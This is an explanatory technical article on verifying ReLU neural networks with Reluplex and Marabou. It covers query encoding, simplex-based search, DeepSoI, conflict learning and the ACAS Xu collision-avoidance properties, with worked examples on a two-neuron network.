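# Verifying neural networks with Reluplex and Marabou on properties beyond local robustness

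## Neural network verification and properties other than local robustness

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. A verification tool takes a network and a requirement on its behaviour, then tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement or to find an input for which it doesn't. Researchers at Stanford University published one such tool, Reluplex, in 2017, and Marabou is its successor. Most research in the field has concerned a single requirement, local robustness, which is that small changes to an input must not change the network's answer. Reluplex and Marabou accept many other requirements, and researchers have used them to check neural networks that issue advice to aircraft, steer robots and manage traffic in computer networks.

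### ReLU networks and the limits of testing

A feed-forward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. A neuron in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, computes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Reluplex handles networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

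ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU is active when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged. It is inactive when it receives a negative number, and its output is then 0. If the vector V₁ holds the values of one layer, the values of the next hidden layer are

V₂ = ReLU(W·V₁ + B),

where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector B holds the biases, and ReLU applies to each entry separately. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification treats them as constants. In a classifier, each number in the output layer is the score of one label, and the network's answer is usually the label with the highest score. In a controller, the outputs stand for actions such as a turn or a transmission rate.

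A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs. Fixing which ReLUs are active reduces the network to a single linear function, so the network is piecewise linear. This structure makes exact proofs possible, but they require a lot of computation because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones.

Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs, but the inputs vary continuously. For a controller with five sensor readings, a grid of 100 values per reading has ten billion points, and the network's answer can still change between neighbouring points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, faced this problem with a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They judged that the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work were not enough to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. Ordinary test sets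 also lack images altered too slightly for people to notice, yet such alterations can change the decision of even the most accurate classifiers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recall this finding, which launched much of the field, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

### Queries and their answers

A requirement usually has a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The network f satisfies it if P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. Cordeiro and colleagues use this form, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also defines a specification as one input condition and one output condition. When P describes a region of inputs and Q a region of outputs, the requirement is an input–output property.

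Because no program can try every x, the solver searches for a violation, a single x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. The user states this search as a query, a set of constraints that the solver tries to satisfy all at once. The query has variables for the inputs, the outputs and the hidden neurons. Linear equations relate these variables through the weighted sums, and each hidden neuron adds one ReLU constraint. Further inequalities express P and the negation of Q. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) places this method in an older tradition of software verification, in which engineers encode a program and a property as one logical formula and an automatic solver decides whether anything satisfies it.

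The solver has two conclusive answers, SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). SAT means that some assignment of values meets all the constraints. When the query describes a violation, the input part of that assignment is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. UNSAT means that no such assignment exists, so the property holds for every input that meets P. UNSAT can't be checked as quickly, because there is no single input to run. If the solver reaches its time limit first, the question remains open. On one property of the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues obtained UNSAT for 41 networks and a timeout for another four. Both answers are about the query and not directly about the requirement, so if a user writes a query for a desirable behaviour instead of a violation, SAT is the result they want.

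A very small network from the Reluplex paper shows both answers. It has one input x, two hidden ReLUs h₁ and h₂, and one output y. The weights that Katz and colleagues print give

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The output is therefore |x|. The paper describes the output as always equal to the input, but by these equations that is true only when x is zero or positive. The error does not affect the paper's query, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1.

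Suppose first that the output y must stay below 0.5 for every input x between 0 and 1. A violation must satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, which is the query in the paper. (The upper limit on y excludes nothing, since the output cannot exceed 1 on these inputs.) The query is satisfiable (SAT), and Reluplex finds the counterexample x = 0.5, y = 0.5.

Now suppose the output must stay below 1.5 for every input between −1 and 1. The matching query is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y ≤ 2. The query is UNSAT because |x| never exceeds 1 on this range, so the requirement holds. A solver has to derive this from the three equations. It cannot use the range of each neuron alone, because h₁ and h₂ can each reach 1, so their sum would appear able to reach 2.

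### Local robustness

The Reluplex paper calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if, for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network assigns the same label to x and x′. Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference between the two inputs in any one coordinate, so every pixel of an image may change at once, each by at most δ. For networks that output a quantity instead of a label, Cordeiro and colleagues give a variant that limits how much the output may change.

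Local robustness at an input x translates mechanically into queries. The input condition is a box around x that extends δ in each direction. A violation occurs when some other label scores at least as well as the original one. The user can run a separate query for each other label, so a classifier of ten digits needs nine. Repeating the check with different values of δ narrows down where robustness ends. Katz and colleagues tried five values at each of five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one aircraft network. At the first input, Reluplex found counterexamples for δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exists for 0.025 or 0.01, so the limit for that input lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

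Specifying local robustness requires only one example with a known label and a distance. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) attributes the dominance of this property to the inputs of modern networks, such as images and texts, which consist of so many numbers that describing correct behaviour directly is often impractical or even impossible. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) argues that writing such a description by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the original task. A labelled example avoids this difficulty because it defines correct behaviour for the inputs near it.

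However, the neighbourhood is small. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar images were further apart than 0.05, the largest δ in the 2021 edition of the field's annual tool competition. Proofs of robustness around all the training images would therefore not cover new images, and Geng and colleagues put the share of test images covered at 0%.

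Local robustness has further limits for controllers. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. This training comes with no list of correct actions, so an expert has to choose the situations worth checking and decide what the network should do in each. Each check then covers only inputs close to one situation. A network that gave a pilot the same advice in every situation would also be locally robust everywhere but useless, because a controller should respond to some changes in its input.

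### Other kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties by what the properties refer to. Geometric properties, which include local robustness, depend on distances between data points. Hyper-properties must hold for any input, including inputs far from the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs mean. Sorting properties by what the query must contain is more useful for someone who has to write one.

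Checking a rule about a single decision requires only one copy of the network and a region of inputs with a known meaning. For example, the network in the aircraft system must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This rule comes from knowledge of flying and covers a whole range of distances, angles and speeds. Some other rules of this kind have coverage as narrow as that of local robustness. Zangooei and colleagues criticise earlier checks of Pensieve, a network that selects the bitrate of streamed video, because each check fixed one concrete situation, such as a nearly empty buffer with a particular low throughput, and ruled out the highest bitrate only in that situation.

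Some faults appear only over several decisions. For example, each turn a robot makes may look reasonable, but together the turns bring it back to where it started. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a query that detects such loops in a navigation robot. The query contains one copy of the network per time step. Transition constraints compute each next state from the current state and the network's action, and a last constraint requires the final state to equal the first, so a SAT answer is a loop. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based search had found none, and researchers have also observed loops from these queries in the real world.

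With two copies of the network, a verifier can also compare the outputs on two related inputs. The standard example is monotonicity, which requires that increasing one input move the output only in the expected direction. If a network controls how fast a computer sends data, a higher rate of lost packets should not make it send faster. To check this, the user needs to know only how two sending rates should compare, not the correct rate in any situation. This is a considerable advantage for controllers that have no list of correct actions.

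Constraints can also apply to hidden neurons. Geng and colleagues looked for patterns of active and inactive ReLUs that images of the same digit share. With Marabou, they proved that the network labels every input that follows their pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. This coverage is far better than that of boxes around training images. However, the trained network itself defines the region, so nobody can describe it independently in terms of what the picture shows.

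A second network can represent a condition that nobody knows how to write as a formula. For example, no simple limit on pixel values captures how a change in the weather alters a photograph. Wu and colleagues describe a query that connects an image generator, trained to reproduce such changes, to an image classifier, and they check whether the classifier's answer stays the same across the generator's outputs. A proof applies to real weather only to the extent that the generator reproduces its effects accurately.

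### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Before Reluplex, solvers of this type could handle only very small networks. Katz and colleagues put the limit at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and Kuper and colleagues put it at fewer than ten neurons. In 2017 Reluplex proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. It extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, hence its name. Marabou, a new implementation of the same procedure, followed in 2019 with its own linear solver and support for the maximum function as well as ReLU. Marabou 2.0, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2024, supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint and can produce a checkable proof for some UNSAT answers. By default, it runs a newer procedure, DeepSoI, instead of Reluplex at each stage of its search. On 745 queries from four applications, it was at least twice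 as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

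## How Reluplex and Marabou answer a query

A query combines linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly even in large numbers, with ReLU constraints, which make it hard to solve. Reluplex and Marabou both look first for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then try to adjust those values to satisfy the ReLU constraints too. They split the query into cases only when this fails. They differ mainly in how they handle the ReLU constraints before splitting.

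### The simplex method

Simplex handles the linear part. It stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called its basic variable, as a weighted sum of non-basic variables. Every value starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations, but some values may lie outside their bounds. Simplex then moves the values into their bounds while keeping the equations true.

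Simplex has two operations, update and pivot. An update adds an amount δ to one non-basic variable and adjusts the basic variables to match. For example, if a basic variable equals three times the non-basic one plus other terms, it changes by 3δ. A pivot solves one equation for a different variable, which swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. Pivots are necessary because simplex can update only non-basic variables. When a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex pivots it with a non-basic variable that can move in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds, and then updates the out-of-bounds variable.

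The answer is SAT once every value is within its bounds. It is UNSAT when a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move within its own bounds to bring it closer. For example, if s = p + q must be at least 3 and neither p nor q may exceed 1, the answer is UNSAT once p and q are both 1, because s is then 2 and cannot be raised.

### Repairing and splitting ReLUs

Katz and colleagues extended simplex by giving each ReLU two variables, z for the weighted sum it receives and h for the value it passes on. Simplex treats z and h as unrelated, so they may temporarily violate h = max(0, z), just as a variable may temporarily lie outside its bounds. When all bounds hold but some pair still violates h = max(0, z), Reluplex repairs the pair by setting either h to max(0, z) or z to the current value of h. Each repair is an ordinary simplex update, preceded by a pivot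 if the variable is basic. A repair can therefore push another variable out of bounds, in which case Reluplex returns to simplex steps.

The two-neuron network from the previous section has z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. To enter these equations in the tableau, Reluplex introduces three extra variables,

a₁ = z₁ − x, a₂ = z₂ + x, a₃ = y − h₁ − h₂,

and sets both bounds of each to 0. The query is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. The solver then goes through the following values.

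| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₃ with h₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₁ ≠ max(0, z₁) |
| Repair the ReLU by raising z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
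| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with z₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first pivot rewrites the third equation as h₁ = y − h₂ − a₃, so returning a₃ to 0 raises h₁ to 0.5. The later pivots work the same way. In the last row both ReLU constraints hold, since max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) = 0. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 after one ReLU repair and no case split.

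Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that repairing a ReLU can break a linear constraint, that correcting the constraint can then break the ReLU again, and that only a split ends this cycle. The 2017 implementation therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch sets the lower bound of z to 0, which makes the ReLU active, and the other sets the upper bound of z to 0, which makes it inactive. The query is SAT if either branch has a solution and UNSAT if neither does.

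Splitting on the ReLU h₁ is enough to show that the query −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y ≤ 2 has no solution. If h₁ is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so h₂ = 0 and y = x. If h₁ is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, so h₁ = 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so it cannot reach 1.5. The split on h₁ also fixes the phase of h₂, because it tightens the bounds on x.

Tighter bounds can make even this split unnecessary. Since h₂ is at most 1 and the sum must reach 1.5, h₁ must be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active and x is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, h₂ must be at least 0.5, so x is at most −0.5, a contradiction. Reluplex derives bounds from the tableau throughout its search and fixes a ReLU's phase whenever the bounds rule out the other phase. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.

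The solver can also use contradictory bounds to determine how far to backtrack. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo splits eight, seven and six at once, because no choice in them would have removed the contradiction. Because Reluplex can fall back on splitting, it answers every query correctly given enough time, barring rounding errors.

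### Why some queries take exponential time

Answering a query can take a very long time. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU query has a solution is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

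The hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to choose truth values that make at least one term true in every clause. In the translation, each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

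c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1. If all three are 0, c is 0. The network adds up its n clause values, and the query requires the sum to equal n, so the query's solutions are exactly the truth values that satisfy the formula.

One gap remains, because network inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these by requiring

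max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε. This does not work: at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which the requirement allows. The formula "p or p or p, and not-p or not-p or not-p" has no solution, yet p = 0.5 would satisfy its translation. A requirement that does work is max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) = ½, which only x = 0 and x = 1 meet.

The proof that solutions are quick to check has a gap as well. It uses a satisfying input as the evidence but doesn't show that some satisfying input always has a reasonably short decimal or fractional form. A list of ReLU phases is safer evidence because fixing every phase leaves only a linear problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs both halves of the original proof, confirms the result, and extends the hardness to networks with just one layer and simple specifications. *Reachability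 In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also proves hardness when every weight and bias is either c or −c. Restricting the network's structure therefore doesn't avoid the hardness in general, although many practical queries are much easier than the worst case.

General-purpose solvers ran into this difficulty even on simple queries. In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight such queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query required one output to reach a given constant, and all eight had solutions. CVC4 and Z3, which handle logical formulas that contain arithmetic, solved none. Two similar solvers, Yices and MathSat, solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the others. Judging by its logs, it was fast when it needed no case split and failed otherwise. Reluplex solved all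 eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Marabou can pass a query to Gurobi, and Gurobi does far better with good starting bounds. In the 2022 experiments by Wu and colleagues, Gurobi solved 673 of 990 robustness queries from an exact encoding, while a case-splitting search with ordinary linear solving solved 463.

### Bounds before search in Marabou

Marabou first simplifies the query. In Marabou 2.0, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the preprocessor passes bounds back and forth through all the constraints to narrow the variables' ranges. A ReLU whose input cannot be negative becomes the equation h = z, and one whose input cannot be positive becomes h = 0. The preprocessor also merges variables that must be equal and removes those that can take only one value. These steps would almost entirely solve the first query on the two-neuron network. With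 x between 0 and 1, h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, which leaves y = x and no ReLU to search over.

The preprocessor also prepares the remaining constraints for splitting. For y = max(x₁, x₂), it introduces a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, which must both be nonnegative. The maximum equals one of its arguments, so the two cases are a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0. Each case needs only a new bound. Adding an equation would force simplex to recompute its tableau, and avoiding this more than halved simplex's running time.

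Marabou then calculates bounds layer by layer. The simplest form of bound propagation gives each neuron an interval, but intervals discard the relations between neurons. They therefore cannot rule out y ≥ 1.5 in the two-neuron network with x between −1 and 1. Marabou's default analysis, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, keeps linear relations instead. If the input of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies on or below the straight line

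h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the two neurons, this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The analysis adds these bounds, which cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves that the query with y ≥ 1.5 is UNSAT before any search begins.

This analysis requires a network with layers, but a Marabou query is only a set of constraints, so Marabou reconstructs the layers from the constraints where it can. This reconstruction matters for properties other than robustness because their queries often join several copies of a network. If transition constraints link each copy to the next, Marabou can treat the chain as one long network and carry bounds from the first state to the last. Marabou repeats the analysis after every split because the newly fixed phase may tighten other ranges.

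### DeepSoI

If bounds do not settle the query, Marabou has to search. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, without regard to how the repair affects the others. Its replacement as the default, DeepSoI, measures the error of all the ReLUs together and tries to bring the total down to zero. ("SoI" stands for sum of infeasibilities.)

Wu and colleagues first replace each ReLU by three linear inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line from the bound analysis. Together they enclose a triangle that contains the true ReLU and some extra points. If even this looser problem has no solution, the original has none either. Otherwise, simplex or Gurobi finds a solution to the looser problem, and each ReLU has the error

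E = min(h − z, h).

The term h − z is the error if the ReLU should be active, and h is the error if it should be inactive. Inside the triangle, neither term can be negative, and E is zero only if the ReLU constraint holds. An assignment with zero total error therefore solves the query.

The minimum in this formula makes the total hard to minimise directly. DeepSoI therefore guesses a phase for every ReLU and keeps only the matching term, which makes the total a linear function that a linear solver can minimise. If the result is above zero, DeepSoI picks a ReLU at random, changes its guessed phase and minimises again. It always accepts a change that lowers the total, and it accepts one that raises the total with probability exp(−β·increase) so that it can escape combinations that no single change improves. With β = 10, the value Wu and colleagues used, it has a 37% chance of accepting an increase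 of 0.1.

In the earlier two-neuron network, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, the looser problem has the false solution x = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 0.25. If DeepSoI treats both ReLUs as active, the total is (h₁ − x) + (h₂ + x) = y, which cannot fall below 0.5. If it switches the second ReLU to inactive, the total becomes h₁ − x + h₂ = y − x, which reaches zero at the true solution x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.

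Random search of this kind is good at finding solutions, but it can prove that none exist only by trying every combination of phases. DeepSoI therefore stops after a few rejected changes (two in the experiments), and Marabou splits the query on the ReLU whose phase changes have recently had the largest effect on the total error. Adding DeepSoI to the same case-splitting search raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711 of 990, and choosing splits by their effect on the error raised it to 730.

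### Dividing a query among processors

Marabou can also divide a query before or during the search and run the parts on separate processors. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) introduced this method as Split-and-Conquer. Each part gets a time limit, and if a part reaches it, Marabou divides that part again and gives the new parts more time. The whole query is SAT if any part is SAT, and UNSAT if every part is UNSAT.

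A query can be divided by input range or by neuron phase. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of splitting a query with an input between 0 and 4 into two, one where the input is between 0 and 2 and another where it is between 2 and 4. This works well when there are few inputs, as in many controllers. An image has too many pixels for halving the range of one to help much. By default, Marabou 2.0 divides input ranges only if the query has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on neuron phases. When splitting on phases, it helps to choose a neuron whose input range extends about equally far on either side of zero, since the two resulting queries are then similarly difficult. Alternatively, all processors can work on the same undivided query with different random choices in DeepSoI, and the first to finish provides the answer.

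### Which constraints a query may contain

The same approach works for any constraint that divides into a finite number of linear cases. Marabou 2.0 also handles some curved functions, but with weaker methods.

| Constraints | Typical use | Treatment in Marabou 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations and inequalities | Input ranges, comparisons of outputs, linear transition constraints | Exact, through simplex |
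| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping, disjunction | Activation functions, low-precision networks, conditions joined by "or" | Exact, through case splits |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Smooth activation functions | Linear bounds, with step-by-step refinement |
| Softmax, product of two variables | Conversion of scores to probabilities, state-dependent dynamics | Linear bounds only |

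A disjunction lists alternative sets of linear constraints and requires at least one set to hold. It can describe irregular regions, such as all the positions where a robot is inside one of several obstacles. Marabou can also produce unsatisfiability proofs for every constraint in the second row except rounding and clipping.

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so no finite number of linear cases describes them exactly. Marabou encloses the curve between straight lines and solves the resulting query. If that query is UNSAT, so is the original, because every point on the curve lies between the lines. But a solution may lie off the curve. For example, the sigmoid equals 0.5 at input 0, but the lines might allow 0.7. Marabou then adds lines that exclude the false point and tries again. This refinement is not guaranteed to finish in general. Marabou does not refine softmax or products this way,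 so queries that contain them can remain unresolved when the linear bounds are too loose.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, are linear operations, and max-pooling layers take a maximum. Marabou supports both, so it can handle many image classifiers directly, and the 2022 experiments included several. The original Reluplex handles only fully connected networks with ReLUs, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Conv-Reluplex*, run the convolutional and pooling layers on one image, apply Reluplex to the fully connected layers that follow, and try to convert any counterexample back into an image. For a handwritten 6, Reluplex found no counterexample at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 it found one that the network classifies as a 5.

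Here δ limits changes to the features that enter the fully connected layers, not to pixels, so the UNSAT result at 0.2 gives no robustness distance for the image itself. The conversion from features back to an image is also approximate. Its rule for max-pooling can lower values but never raise them, so it cannot reproduce a counterexample in which a feature increased. Still, the original network misclassified all the generated test images, and retraining with similar images raised its accuracy on the test images to 99.65%. The method may be useful for producing training data, but it checks only local robustness.

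Several kinds of requirement fall outside what these constraints can express:

- A query has an answer when one assignment satisfies everything, so requirements that alternate between "every" and "some" do not fit. An example is the requirement that from every state some sequence of commands leads to safety. A violation is a state from which all sequences fail, and no single assignment can demonstrate that.
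- Rates and averages do not fit either. A counterexample disproves "the network is never wrong", but it has no bearing on "the network is wrong at most once in a thousand cases".
- A query covers a fixed number of time steps, because each step requires another network copy.
- Ordinary straight-line distance contains squares, and the motion of a turning vehicle contains sines and cosines. The user has to enclose these functions in linear pieces. If the pieces allow at least everything that the original allows, UNSAT carries over to the real requirement, while each SAT answer needs checking.

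A smaller restriction is that Reluplex accepts only =, ≤ and ≥, not strict inequalities. If a rule allows an output y of up to 3, a violation is y > 3, but the user has to write y ≥ 3 and may then receive a counterexample with y = 3, which doesn't violate the rule.

### Learning from failed branches

Users usually run a series of related queries, narrowing an input range, tightening an output limit or dividing a difficult region, and the solver starts from scratch each time. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, changed Marabou so that it keeps some information from earlier queries. When a branch turns out to be impossible, Marabou records the combination of ReLU phases that led to it as a conflict.

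Suppose a query on the two-neuron network allows x from −1 to 0.4 and requires y ≥ 0.5. If h₁ is active, y equals x and cannot exceed 0.4, so "h₁ active" is a conflict. This conflict stays valid if the next query narrows the range of x or requires y ≥ 0.7. But if the next query allows x up to 1, x = 0.5 is a solution with h₁ active, and the old conflict would wrongly exclude it. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reusing a conflict is safe if both queries concern the same network and the new input and output regions lie inside the old ones.

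During the search, a separate solver for true-or-false formulas compares the current phases with the stored conflicts. It may find that the current branch is impossible, or that some ReLU has only one possible phase left. For example, if "h₃ active and h₅ active" is a conflict, then fixing h₃ as active forces h₅ to be inactive.

The benefit depends on how the queries are related. Elsaleh and colleagues tested 491 queries from the training of a control certificate for spacecraft docking, all of which required dividing the input region. Each smaller region lies inside the one it came from, so its query can reuse every conflict from the larger region's query, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In a search for the largest robust distance around an image, a query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with larger distances, and the time fell by a smaller proportion, from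 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Retraining changes the network's weights, so under the same safety condition, queries on a new version of a controller cannot reuse conflicts from the previous version.

Those recorded conflicts may include phases that did not contribute to the failure, so they apply less widely. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggested using unsatisfiability proofs to derive better conflicts. When linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an impossible inequality such as 0 ≥ 1, and the solver can drop any phase whose constraints are not used in that sum. According to Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Marabou now has such a method, PICID, for use within a single query.

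Davis and Wu add a step that gathers information before any branch has failed. Marabou tentatively fixes each undecided ReLU in one phase, then the other, and recalculates the bounds each time. If one phase is impossible, the other must hold throughout the query. If fixing a phase forces the phase of another ReLU, Marabou stores the implication. In the two-neuron network, for example, fixing h₁ as active limits x to between 0 and 1, which forces h₂ to be inactive. Marabou uses these implications to discard branches and shorten conflicts. With 20 minutes per query, the added step raised the number of UNSAT answers on the aircraft networks from 99 to 124, while the number of counterexamples stayed at 24. On a set of language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more queries UNSAT with the step but found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search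 order.

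## Rules for a single decision: the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, φ1 to φ10, on the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These properties are the best-known rules about a single decision. Developers of verification tools still use them as a benchmark, so results exist from both 2017 and 2026.

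### The table and the 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of systems whose designers compute the advice in advance. They model an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty and look for the advice that makes collisions least likely without too many unnecessary alerts. The result is a table that scores each piece of advice, or advisory, in each situation. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft and advises only on horizontal manoeuvres. Its table takes more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware.

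Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks to make each lookup faster. Together, they take less than 3 MB. They can sometimes outperform the table, because a network's output varies continuously while the table has only separate entries. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a simulated encounter in which the network alerted its aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table, early enough to avoid a near mid-air collision.

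Seven quantities describe an encounter between the system's own aircraft and another aircraft, the intruder. Five of them are inputs to the network:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the own aircraft, relative to its heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the own aircraft's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

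Both angles are measured counterclockwise and range from −π to π radians, so θ is positive when the intruder is on the left. The two aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ = 0 and in opposite directions when ψ = π or −π.

The other two quantities determine which network the system uses. One is τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which there are nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. This gives 9 × 5 = 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

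Each network scores five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest. A user who overlooks this difference will write a query about the worst advisory instead of the best.

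### What the ten properties require

The table groups the properties by what they require of the scores. Angles are in radians, and "any" means that the property does not restrict that input.

| Property | Required output | Networks | ρ | θ | ψ | Own speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | All 45 | At least 55,947.691 | any | any | At least 1,145 | At most 60 |
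| φ2 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | At least 55,947.691 | any | any | At least 1,145 | At most 60 |
| φ3 | Clear of conflict does not win | 42 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | At least 3.10 | At least 980 | At least 960 |
| φ4 | Clear of conflict does not win | The same 42 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | At least 1,000 | 700 to 800 |
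| φ7 | Neither strong turn wins | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 100 | 0 to 60,760 | any | any | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| φ5 | Strong right wins | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 0 | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 |
| φ6 | Clear of conflict wins | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 0 | 12,000 to 62,000 | −π to −0.7, or 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
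| φ9 | Strong left wins | Previously weak right, τ = 5 | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | −π to −π + 0.01 | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| φ10 | Clear of conflict wins | Previously strong left, τ = 20 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.01 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| φ8 | Weak left or clear of conflict wins | Previously weak left, τ = 100 | 0 to 60,760 | −π to −0.75π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |

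φ1 and φ2 concern an intruder that is at least 17 km away and much slower than the own aircraft. In φ3 the aircraft approach each other head-on, and in φ4 the own aircraft catches up with a slower one directly ahead. φ7 rules out strong turns when vertical separation will last another 100 seconds.

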